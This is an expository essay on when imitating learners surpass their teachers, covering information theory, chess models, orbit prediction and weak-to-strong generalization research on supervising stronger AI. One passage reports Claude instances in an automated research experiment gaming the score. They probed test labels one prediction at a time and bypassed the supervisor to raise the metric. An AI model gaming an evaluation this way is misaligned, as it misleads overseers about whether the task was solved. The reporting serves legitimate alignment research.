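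Evidence from the signers in Nicaragua supports Heyes's claim about understanding minds. Pyers and Senghas (2009) tested whether the signers could tell that a person who had not seen an object move would look for it in the old place. Many of the older signers, adults with few signs for thinking and believing, did poorly. Two years later, they had learned more of these signs from younger people and did better. Adults are unlikely to have improved through maturation, so the language they learned from others probably helped them reason about beliefs.

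Language is the hardest case for Heyes. Chimpanzees raised in human homes did not learn to talk, but she can attribute that to their weaker general learning and different temperament. Homesigning children are harder to explain this way, because they could not have learned all the structure in their gestures from their mothers' gestures.

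## Outperforming the people one imitates

In Henrich's model, most people who copy an expert fall short, and skills advance only because the next generation copies the few who do better than the expert. An AI system that learns to predict what people write seems even less likely to surpass its sources, because its training rewards it only for reproducing them. One argument concludes that it cannot surpass them at all.

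1. Training rewards an imitator for reproducing what its sources do.
2. Processing data cannot add information to it.
3. So an imitator cannot do better than its sources.

Step 1 is close to a definition. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that an imitating system is generally not meant to outperform its expert. But designers' intentions don't determine what a system can do, and most systems imitate many people at once. Step 2 is based on a theorem, but the theorem limits something other than skill.

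### What the data-processing inequality limits

Suppose that W is some fact about the world, X is data about it, and Y is whatever a person or machine produces from X without any other contact with W. The data-processing inequality, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) state it in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, is

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Here I(X; W) is the mutual information between X and W, which measures in bits how much X reduces uncertainty about W. If a blurred photograph retains no trace of a license number, no software can recover the number from that photograph alone.

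The inequality limits what a learner can get from all of its data combined, but the argument draws a conclusion about the skill of the individuals who produced the data. Suppose three people independently answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70 percent of the time, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct. The figures are then as follows.

| | How often right | Information about the correct answer |
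|---|---|---|
| One person's answer | 70% | 0.12 bits |
| The majority answer | 78.4% | 0.25 bits |
| All three answers together | 78.4% at best | 0.31 bits |

A learner that reports the majority answer passes on less information than it received, as the inequality requires. It still does better than any of the three people, because none of them had the other two answers.

The inequality also assumes that the learner gets all its information about the subject from the data. A program that can test its answers against the world has another source.

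### Predicting Brahe's journal

People can also record information that they are unable to use, as Tycho Brahe did in his journal of the position of Mars. Mars sometimes seems to stop, move backward across the sky, and then turn around again. If the hypothetical AI in *If Anyone Builds It* could work out when this would happen, it would predict his entries better, so training would strengthen whatever parts of it worked that out.

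*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes Brahe as predicting planets' positions by interpolation, or filling in values between known ones. Johannes Kepler later used Brahe's records to work out that planets move in ellipses, and could derive their positions from that. Because of the data-processing inequality, Kepler too could not get more information about Mars from the records than they contained, but he got much more than Brahe did.

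The example works because the planets determined what Brahe wrote. It works less well for writing that depends on the writer's beliefs. Brahe thought the sun went around the earth, so an AI predicting his views on astronomy would have to reproduce that view, even if it had inferred that he was wrong. Learning to predict people can therefore give a system an ability it does not show while imitating them.

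*If Anyone Builds It* claims only that prediction could, in principle, let an AI surpass its teachers. Whether current designs and data are good enough is treated as a separate question.

### Learners with limited computing power

Oddly, mutual information also ignores how hard information is to extract. The product of two large primes determines what they are, so in this sense it contains all the information about them, although nobody knows a practical way to recover them if they are large enough. Similarly, Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules of chess and AlphaZero, the program that learned the game from those rules by self-play, both have short descriptions. By the standard measures, AlphaZero therefore learned almost nothing when it became better than any human player.

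They propose a measure for learners that have limited time to compute. It considers every program that can assign probabilities to the data within the time limit, and selects the one with the smallest total of

length of the program + average bits needed to encode the data using it

The length of the selected program is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure that such a learner can find. The other term measures the part of the data that still looks random to the learner.

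To test the idea, Finzi and colleagues trained language models on rows of 64 cells, each on or off. A fixed rule updates each cell based on its state and the states of its two neighbors. The models saw a starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. With one rule they quickly learned all there was to learn, and with another they made no progress. With a third, rule 54, they kept improving as they trained, and the estimated epiplexity was much higher. All three rules are equally short, so a rule's length does not show how much a learner can find in its results.

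A learner may need skills that its source never used. Finzi and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery. The author can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterward, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to work it out from the clues.

In one experiment, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities for which symbol follows which. The model received part of the table and had to predict the sequence. To do this well, it had to estimate the missing probabilities from the symbols it had already seen. It learned to do so, even though the program that generated the sequences never estimated anything. This is a counterexample to the idea that imitation can teach only the skills used to produce the data.

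However, more structure is not always better. When Finzi and colleagues gave a model enough computing power to work through rule 54 step by step, it apparently switched to applying the short rule, and its epiplexity fell. Some of the structure that weaker models learned had substituted for calculations they lacked the computing power to do.

The extra structure may also fail to help with a particular task. In another experiment, they trained models on records of chess games, placing the final position either before or after the moves. The models that saw the final position first had a harder prediction task and learned more structure. They later judged more accurately which side was ahead but were no better at solving chess puzzles.

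### Why a perfect copy cannot win

The definition of transcendence that Zhang and colleagues give makes it possible to test the ceiling argument mathematically. Suppose there are *k* experts, and expert *i* answers each question according to a set of probabilities *f*ᵢ. Let *R*(*f*) be the average score of those answers on a set of test questions. A model *f̂* trained on the experts' answers transcends them if

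*R*(*f̂*) > max(*R*(*f*₁), …, *R*(*f*ₖ))

If every expert is equally likely to answer every question, the model that imitates them best is their average:

*f̂* = (*f*₁ + … + *f*ₖ) ÷ *k*

A perfect copy of a group of experts who all answer the same questions scores the average of their scores. If the experts score 50, 60 and 70, the copy scores 60. An average can never be higher than the best score in it, so Zhang and colleagues prove that the ceiling argument is correct in this case.

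Abreu and colleagues describe three ways a model can escape this result. It can choose its answers differently from its sources (skill denoising), learn from experts who write about different things (skill selection), or answer questions that none of its sources could (skill generalization).

### Cancelling errors

A language model calculates a probability for each possible answer, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. At temperature 1, it gives each answer with its calculated probability. At lower temperatures, it favors the more probable answers more strongly. The usual method raises each probability to the power of 1 ÷ temperature and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

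Suppose a group of chess players choose the best move in a position 40 percent of the time. In the first case, they spread the other 60 percent evenly over six worse moves. In the second, they choose one particular worse move 45 percent of the time and spread the remaining 15 percent over five other moves. The table shows how often a model that has learned these probabilities exactly would choose the best move.

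| Temperature | Mistakes spread evenly | A shared favorite mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a faithful copy) | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 38% |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% | 24% |
| Near 0 (always the most common move) | 100% | 0% |

A model that always takes the players' most common move is always right when their mistakes are scattered, because no single mistake is as common as the best move. It is always wrong if the players share a favorite mistake. Lowering the temperature only slightly still helps a little in that case, because it removes the rarer mistakes. Simon's signing shows both effects, since he used his parents' most common handshapes more often than they did, including one that was wrong.

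The Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem in 1785 that explains why taking the most common answer can work so well. Suppose an odd number of people vote independently between two options, and each is right with the same probability, which is above one half. The majority is then right more often than a single voter, and adding voters brings it ever closer to certainty. For three voters who are each right 70 percent of the time, the chance that at least two are right is

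0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

With eleven such voters, the majority is right about 92 percent of the time. If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority vote among three is right only about 35 percent of the time. When there are more than two options, the correct answer can win with fewer than half the votes, as the best chess move does in the table.

Voters' independence matters as much as their accuracy. Suppose that on a fifth of all questions every voter believes the same wrong answer, and on the rest each voter is right 87.5 percent of the time, independently of the others. Each voter is still right 70 percent of the time, but the majority can be right at most 80 percent of the time, however many people vote.

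### The chess models

Zhang and colleagues tested this route on games from the website Lichess, which had about a billion from the first ten months of 2023. They trained three models, limited to games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The training data contained only the moves and results as text, without the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

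At a temperature of 0.001, the models with the 1000 and 1300 limits both reached a rating of about 1500. At temperature 1, neither beat its best sources, which is what the proof about perfect copies would suggest. For the model with the 1000 limit, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23 to 30 percent. The estimated chance of winning rose by an average of only about 2 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. A weaker player may play sensibly for most of a game and lose through one blunder, so avoiding a few blunders can raise a rating a lot.

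The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players make less varied mistakes, so a vote cancels fewer of them. Higher-rated players' moves in common positions were less varied, which fits this explanation. But Zhang and colleagues compared only three groups of players, and could measure variety only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, mostly near the start or end of a game.

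Counting votes does not fully describe what the model does, because after about fifteen moves almost every position is new and the data contain at most one player's choice for it. The model has to treat similar positions alike before their players' errors can cancel, and this depends on its inductive bias. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise.

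### A hundred experts who are usually wrong

Abreu and colleagues used invented facts to control exactly what each source knew. They took a large network of real facts from Wikidata, an online database, and gave the people and places in it fictional names. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs of sentences such as "The *relation* of *A* is *B*." When an expert did not know a fact, it substituted a random name of the right type, such as one country for another.

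In one experiment, a small language model was trained on paragraphs from 100 experts who each knew 20 percent of the facts. The model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20 percent.

Such a large gain is possible because the wrong answers were so scattered. On a typical question, about 20 of the 100 experts would give the correct answer. If the other 80 chose at random among 50 wrong names, each wrong name would get fewer than two votes on average. Real people's errors are rarely so scattered. Many people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, for example, and taking their most common answer would make that error more frequent.

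### Following whoever knows the topic

Even if most people are wrong about Australia's capital, those who know the answer may write about Australia more often. A model can then learn mainly from them without having to identify them.

Suppose a lawyer is right about 90 percent of legal questions and 30 percent of questions on cryptography, while a cryptographer has the opposite scores. Each gets 60 percent on a test with equal numbers of both. If they write equally often about both subjects, a faithful copy also scores 60 percent. If each instead supplies 90 percent of the text on their own subject, the copy's score on either subject is

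0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%

The copy now beats both experts at temperature 1. This does not contradict the proof that a perfect copy cannot do so, because the proof assumes that all the experts are equally likely to answer each question.

Abreu and colleagues show that, for two experts A and B, this kind of gain requires the average over test questions of

(A's score − B's score) × (A's share of the text − B's share of the text)

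to be greater than zero. In other words, the better expert on a question must tend to write more about it. This is not enough to guarantee a gain, because if A is better on every subject, mixing in B's text can only lower the copy's score.

They tested this route by dividing their invented facts into 5,000 topics and giving the experts different specialties. With enough experts, a model could answer nearly every question even when each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to what they knew. But in every version they tested, an expert was at least five times as likely to state a fact from a topic it knew completely as one from a topic it knew nothing about, and people who write on the internet may not keep as closely to what they know.

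### Combining facts that no expert holds

Cancelling errors and following experts both require at least one source to know the answer. To study questions that no source could answer, Abreu and colleagues used two-hop questions, such as who is the mayor of the town where Ana was born. They trained a language model with a billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, on the experts' single facts and on up to 80,000 two-hop facts. For each two-hop fact, one expert knew both parts. They then asked the model questions whose parts came from different experts.

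| Training or method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Shortcuts that do not combine facts | 20% |
| Training on 80,000 two-hop facts | 34% |
| Also phrasing the single facts in varied ways | 37% |
| Writing out the intermediate step before answering | Over 60% |

The model knew nearly all of the single facts, so when it failed to answer a two-hop question, it usually knew both of the facts it needed. The pupil who studied with two librarians remembered fewer single facts but did much better on these questions, because she could always combine two facts that she remembered. The model's accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added two-hop examples, which suggests that it learned to combine facts partly by seeing it done.

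Writing out the intermediate step helps because it splits the question into two, each of which some expert could answer. If the model first writes the name of Ana's birthplace, it then only has to recall who is mayor there. No expert knew the final answer, so the model still gains something, but the gain comes from using known facts in the right order.

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their three routes leave out the discovery of new skills. Kepler found a rule that appeared in none of Brahe's entries, so he did more than vote among them or combine two of them.

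### Predicting orbits without finding the law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran an experiment close to the Brahe example. They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict the planets' positions from their earlier positions. For solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position.

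They then tested whether the model could use what it had learned for a related task. They trained it further on 1 percent of the gravitational forces acting on planets in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on forces in 10,000 other systems and had a program search for a formula that fit the model's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One involved only the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a single mass, and none was close to Newton's law, which makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

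With a comparison model, the program found the correct law every time, but that model was given the masses, relative positions and velocities, whereas the transformer had to infer what it could from positions. The test is still informative, because a learner that had found one general law should not behave as if each sample had its own law.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern with models trained on moves in the board game Othello. When they trained a model further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The model had learned enough to predict which moves could come next without learning the full position.

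### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval by a separate symbol. The model had to learn which intervals were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their own models the coordinates as numbers and added random errors to the positions during training so that small mistakes would not grow as the models predicted further ahead.

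They then looked for physical quantities in the models' internal activity. The table shows how well a simple formula could read off each quantity, where 1 is a perfect score.

| What the model could see | Shape of the orbit | Gravitational force |
|---|---|---|
| The last 100 positions | 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| The last 2 positions | About 0.9 | 0.999 |

The model represented orbits as ellipses, much as Kepler did, when it had a long record of positions, but it represented forces, as Newton did, when it had only two. The model with the long record predicted more accurately, so training on prediction alone did not favor representing forces. But Brahe had missed the ellipses, so this somewhat supports the claim that a predictor could discover more than he did.

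Liu and colleagues are too generous in saying that the model that saw two positions discovered Newton's account of force. Without gravity a planet would move in a straight line, and the force determines how far its path bends. Any accurate predictor that sees only the last two positions therefore has to calculate something very like the force. The researchers chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more. They also acknowledge that their method can find only quantities that someone knows to look for.

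*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that another predictive model recovered Kepler's law relating the size of an orbit to how often a planet completes it. The model learned from simulated positions and velocities, without labels for any physical quantity. Its internal frequencies were lower for larger orbits, scaling with orbit size to the power of −1.4991, compared with −1.5 in Kepler's law. This is good evidence that the model represented how often each orbit repeats, but weaker evidence that it had found the law, because correct frequencies for individual orbits will follow Kepler's law whether or not the model represents any connection between them.

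Supplying a model with some of the physics can improve its predictions. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on planetary positions and also had them predict angular momentum, which stays constant as a planet orbits its star. The added task made the models' orbit forecasts more accurate, even though the models did not use the angular momentum predictions when forecasting. But Christou and colleagues also found that a model could get better at estimating a physical quantity without becoming more reliable over long periods.

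*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) observes that many AI models in physics predict well with little computation but don't represent the underlying equations, and that their developers no longer regard this as a problem. It may not be a problem for someone who wants to know where Mars will be next month. It matters more to someone using the same knowledge to plan a flight there, because a spacecraft can fire its engines and leave the kind of orbit the model learned to predict.

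## Learning from a weaker supervisor

The imitative models that beat their sources did so mostly by learning from many people at once. A learner can also beat a single, less capable teacher. AI researchers began to study this case closely in 2023, because people may one day have to supervise the training of systems that are better at the task than they are.

### Why the question arose

Companies train chatbots partly by having people rate the answers, then adjusting the model to give more answers like the ones rated highly. This works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No rater could check whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. A model trained to match the raters' judgments may also learn their mistakes.

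Burns and his colleagues at OpenAI could not test this on superhuman models, so they used a small language model in place of the human rater and a large one in place of the superhuman system. All the models had already gone through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. The experiment then had three steps.

1. They trained the small model on questions with correct answers and had it answer new questions. Its answers, many of them wrong, are called weak labels.
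2. They trained the large model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher. This score is the ceiling.

They summarized each result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor gets 60 percent right, the student 72 percent and the ceiling model 80 percent, the student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, one that does as well as if it had learned from correct answers has a PGR of 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR. The PGR does not measure the size of the gap. Scores of 78, 79.2 and 80 percent also give 0.6, although that student gained only 1.2 points.

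### How much of the gap students recovered

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every comparison, but by very different amounts.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Above 0.2, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and up to about 0.4 when the two models were closer in size |
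| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

On the language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, a model four years older. Larger students recovered more of the gap on these questions but less in chess.

The third task is called reward modeling because developers use the predicted preferences as a reward when they train a chatbot. It is the closest of the three to what human raters do, and it had the worst results.

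Burns and colleagues found methods that improved the results on some tasks, but none that worked on all of them. One method rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when these contradicted the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. In chess, results improved when the supervisor trained a slightly larger model, which then trained a larger one, and so on. This made little difference to the language questions and none to reward modeling. The PGR for reward modeling rose by 0.1 to 0.2 when the student first practiced predicting the text of the chatbot answers, without seeing which ones people preferred.

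Later results with publicly available models vary just as much. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) had GPT-2 supervise Qwen-14B, which has about 14 billion parameters.

| Questions | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (SciQ) | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 0.46 |
| Everyday situations (CosmosQA) | 67.2% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 0.21 |
| Facts in a passage (BoolQ) | 64.9% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 0.04 |

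When they added the reward for confidence, the student's score on BoolQ fell to 62.2 percent, which was lower than its supervisor's.

### Random errors average out

A student can beat its teacher partly because random mistakes cancel out. If one teacher labels each question only once, the student has no majority answer to follow, but the teacher's errors can still cancel out across similar questions.

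Suppose that 60 percent of the film reviews containing the word "gripping" are positive. A teacher labels the reviews and gets a random 30 percent of them wrong. Of the reviews with "gripping" in them, the teacher will call

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54 percent

positive. The word still points the right way, but its lead over 50 percent has shrunk from 10 points to 4. Chance variation in a percentage falls with the square root of the number of reviews, so the student needs about (10 ÷ 4)² = 6.25 times as many labels to see the smaller lead equally clearly. For an error rate of *e*, the factor is

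1 ÷ (1 − 2*e*)²

This comes to about 1.6 for an error rate of 10 percent and 25 for an error rate of 40 percent. At 50 percent the labels contain no information, so no number of them is enough. Below 50 percent, a student with plenty of labels can become much more accurate than its teacher.

Burns and colleagues point out that a weak model's errors are harder to deal with than random ones because they depend on the question. Such a model tends to fail on the same kinds of question, so collecting more of its labels only repeats the mistakes.

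### Which errors the student inherits

Suppose a teacher labels 400 film reviews as positive or negative. The reviews are of four kinds, three of them negative, with 100 reviews of each kind. Two students learn from the teacher's labels. One treats each kind separately and gives every review of a kind the label the teacher used most for that kind. The other does the same but treats the three negative kinds as one.

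| Kind of review | Teacher right | Student who separates all four kinds | Student who groups the negative kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Complaints | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Mild disappointment | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Sarcastic praise | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Total out of 400 | 240 (60%) | 300 (75%) | 400 (100%) |

The teacher usually takes sarcasm literally. The student that separates all four kinds corrects the teacher's scattered errors but learns this systematic one and makes it worse, as Simon did with his parents' wrong handshape for vehicles. Its overall score still rises from 60 to 75 percent, so someone looking only at the score would miss the problem.

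The other student avoids the error because it already groups sarcasm with complaints. The teacher labeled 80 + 70 + 10 = 160 of the 300 negative reviews negative, a bare majority, so this student labels all 300 negative. If the teacher had been right about only 50 of the mildly disappointed reviews instead of 70, the count would have been 140 and this student would have got all 300 wrong.

Real students copy some errors and avoid others. In the OpenAI experiments, students usually agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right 60 percent of the time and its student agrees with it 75 percent of the time, then at least 15 percent of the student's answers are mistakes it shares with the supervisor. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors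 of one pretrained model may be hard for another to fit with limited data.

Longer training makes copying worse. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, even before it had seen all the labels once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked raised the PGR by about 0.05 for reward modeling and 0.15 for the language questions. But the researchers could find that peak only by checking against correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman system would not have.

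### What the theory explains

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, when a student cannot copy its teacher exactly, its error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount they still disagree after training. If the teacher's average squared error is 5 and the student still differs from the teacher by 2 on the same measure, the student's error is at most 3. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a similar result for other measures of error.

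Disagreeing with a teacher guarantees improvement for a geometric reason. Training finds the answers closest to the teacher's among those the student can represent. If the student can also represent the correct answers, then teacher, student and truth form a triangle in which the angle at the student is at least a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the squared distance from student to truth plus the squared distance from student to teacher. The guarantee fails if the student cannot represent the truth.

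Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, object that a student of this kind may only have a different inductive bias from its teacher, like the student that groups the negative reviews, and may not be stronger. They therefore studied a student that could represent everything its teacher could, and much more. Both were two-layer networks in which the first layer was random and fixed, and only the second learned. The teacher had few units and learned from correct answers. The student had far more units and no pretraining, and it learned only from the teacher's labels.

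The student did better than its teacher if training stopped early. Training fits the broadest patterns in the labels first. In this setup, the correct answers follow those patterns, while the teacher's errors, which occur because it has too few units, are spread over finer ones. Stopping early therefore lets the student learn most of the correct answers and few of the errors. If it trains to the end, it copies the teacher and does no better.

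Medvedev and colleagues measured error on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. In the most favorable case, the student's error was roughly the square of the teacher's, so a teacher with an error of 0.05 could produce a student with an error of about 0.0025, and a teacher with an error of 0.5 could produce a student with an error of about 0.25. They also proved that if the teacher has learned as well as it can, no student of this type can do much better than the square, so the student's error can approach zero only if the teacher's does.

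The result requires that the correct answers follow patterns that training picks up early, so this student did not start entirely blank. Its gain came from an inductive bias that suited the problem, as the no-free-lunch theorem would lead us to expect.

Medvedev's networks could not learn new features because their first layer was fixed. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a student that can. The data resemble pictures made up of patches. Some pictures of dogs show an easy sign, such as a face, some show a hard one, such as a tail, and some show both. The weak teacher can use only the easy signs, so it guesses when a picture shows only a tail.

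Suppose 100 pictures of dogs show a face and a tail, and 20 show only a tail. The teacher recognizes the faces and labels the first 100 correctly, then guesses on the other 20 and gets about 10 right. About 110 of the 120 pictures with a tail now have the correct label. A student that can recognize tails will learn that they mean "dog", and can then correct the teacher's wrong guesses. The proof requires pictures with both signs to be much more common than pictures with only the sign the teacher can't recognize.

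Oh and colleagues showed that a student with plenty of data can get nearly every new example right while still disagreeing with many of its teacher's labels. If it kept training until it matched them all, its error rose nearly to the teacher's level. With less data, the student also memorizes irrelevant details of the pictures, and the amount of data determines whether this memorization does harm.

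### Where the gain disappears

A supervisor may also have to label things unlike those it learned from. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, compare this to a radiologist who knows one machine's images and has to interpret scans from another. They trained weak models on ordinary photographs and had them label photographs with 19 types of corruption. For 11 of the 19 types, the student did worse than its supervisor.

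Jeon and colleagues addressed this problem by using several supervisors, some of which handled the new images better than others. The student began with the examples on which all the supervisors agreed, then learned how much weight to give each supervisor. It usually gave the most weight to the best one without being told which that was. They report that this method beat others by more than 30 percent on unfamiliar data. But starting with unanimous answers does not protect the student from mistakes that all the supervisors make.

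More data would not solve the problem either, according to a proof in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025). Under the proof's assumptions, two standard methods are not consistent, meaning that their answers do not approach the correct ones as the amount of data grows without limit. The first method trains the student on the weak labels. In the second, called refinement, the student sees some of the weak labels, writes better ones, and then trains on those.

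The proof treats a language model as a mixture of hidden "concepts", such as different personas it can adopt. The weak labels show which persona people want but also contain a weak model's mistakes, and training on them transfers both. Refinement avoids many of the mistakes, but some uncertainty remains about which persona the labels indicate, so the student keeps some of the unwanted ones. Somerstep and his colleagues describe a third procedure, which is consistent. It uses the weak labels only to identify the right persona and takes everything else from the strong model. In a small experiment with GPT-4o-mini, this procedure taught the persona without reducing accuracy, while training on weak labels made the model less accurate. They say the procedure may not be practical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

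This proof is compatible with the more hopeful ones because their assumptions differ. Somerstep and colleagues assume that the weak labels are biased in a way the student can reproduce, as with the sarcastic reviews. Medvedev and colleagues assume that the teacher's errors are in patterns the student learns late. Only experiments can show which assumption is closer to the truth for a given supervisor and task.

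A student can learn less from a more accurate supervisor. Suppose one teacher is right about 60 percent of the reviews of every kind, and another is right about all of them except the sarcastic ones, which make up a quarter of the total and which it always gets wrong. The second teacher is more accurate, at 75 percent. But a student that follows the majority within each kind will get every review right with the first teacher and only 75 percent right with the second.

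*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a general version of this. A supervisor's usefulness depends on the part of its error that remains after the student has learned from it. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Li and Cai also show that unlabeled data cannot always reveal which supervisor to trust, because two situations that look identical without the correct answers can require opposite choices. A limited number of correct labels can settle the choice, and the number needed depends on how much about it is still unresolved. The results cover only a simple class of learners, in which training on a mixture of labels gives the same result as mixing separately trained students. Fine-tuning a large language model does not have this property.

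### Claude's search for a better method

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had found much better methods for closing the gap than two of its researchers had. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6 a weak supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the kind of task on which the OpenAI experiments had closed the least of the gap. Each instance started from a different vague suggestion, chose its own ideas, ran its own experiments and shared its findings with the others.

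The two researchers had spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude reached 0.97 after five more days, with 800 hours of work across the nine instances at a cost of about $18,000. The results are not fully comparable, because Claude was free to invent new methods and had far more working hours.

The figure of 0.97 also needs care because Claude could submit predictions for scoring as often as it liked. Although it never saw the correct answers, it could adjust its methods to suit the test questions. A fairer test is whether the methods work on tasks Claude had not used. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports the results of this test for Claude's two best methods.

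| Task | Best method | Second-best method |
|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to math problems | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Judging computer code | 0.47 | Worse than no help |

The best method's score on code was still about double what the researchers' methods achieved. But when Anthropic tried one of Claude's methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with its production training systems, the gain was half a point and could have been chance. Anthropic calls this method the most effective one, but Wen and colleagues describe it as one of the top methods and list its PGR on the original task as 0.78. The production test may therefore not have used the method that reached 0.97.

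Claude also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the math task, one instance noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor. On the coding task, instances ran the code to see whether it worked. Some worked out the correct labels for individual test questions by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the results they caught, but none had predicted these tricks.

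### Whether the student acquires an ability or already has it

Training on weak labels could give a student an ability it lacked (acquisition) or bring out one it already had from pretraining (elicitation). Burns and colleagues thought they were doing elicitation. They write that the supervisor need only "elicit what the strong model already knows".

Several results support them. When they showed the largest models five correctly answered examples, without any training, the models did about as well on many of the language questions as models trained on correct answers. Five examples are too few to teach someone science or ethics, so the ability was probably there already. Lang and colleagues trained a student to predict whether it could answer a question correctly, and used its own answer instead of the weak label whenever it expected to be right. This raised the PGR from 0.46 to 0.65 on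 the science questions and from 0.04 to 0.15 on BoolQ. Training the student to make these predictions required correct answers from other sets of questions, but the supervisor had not improved.

Claude's methods, too, bring out abilities that the student already has and do little where it has none. Many of them compare the weak labels with the student's own answers before training, or with how it groups examples internally, and give the labels more weight where the two agree. The second-best method depended heavily on the student's untrained answers, which were much less accurate for code than for math, and it failed on code. Wen and colleagues explain the failed production test similarly, saying that the untrained model's preferences were too faint to correct the labels.

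Other evidence is harder to classify. Burns and colleagues used a simple formula to read correct answers from a student's internal activity. They got 72 percent right before the student trained on weak labels and 78 percent afterward, compared with 82 percent for students fully trained on correct answers. Training on flawed labels made the correct answers easier to find inside the model, but it could have either built something new or reorganized what was there. They also used AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, to supervise a newer model that had learned from images without any labels. The student surpassed AlexNet. Presumably it had already learned to tell many of the things in the pictures apart, and needed the weak labels only to connect them with names.

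In principle, a student can still acquire new abilities from a weaker supervisor. The networks of Medvedev and colleagues had no abilities from earlier training for weak labels to bring out, and the student that learned to recognize dogs by their tails gained that skill from a teacher that lacked it. Both cases are small mathematical models, and nobody has shown that such learning explains much of the gain in large language models. PGR cannot settle the question, because the ceiling also comes from training and may include abilities that the student acquired from the correct answers. Repeating the experiments with students that have the same design but no pretraining, or on tasks that pretraining could not have covered, would help.

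If the gain is mostly elicitation, a student like GPT-4 exceeds its supervisor but not all of its sources. It was trained on a vast amount of human writing, including many discussions of the kinds of question on the test. In that case, the supervisor showed it which task to do, and it had already learned how to do the task from the writing of people who were better at it than the supervisor.

### How far the comparison with human supervisors holds

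The students' earlier reading is also one of the main reasons for doubting that the results will carry over to people supervising superhuman systems, a problem Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. The students had already seen examples of people performing the tasks well, but a superhuman system would not have found examples of superhuman performance in human writing. It might have developed its abilities in some other way, such as by trial and error, and they could be harder to bring out with human labels.

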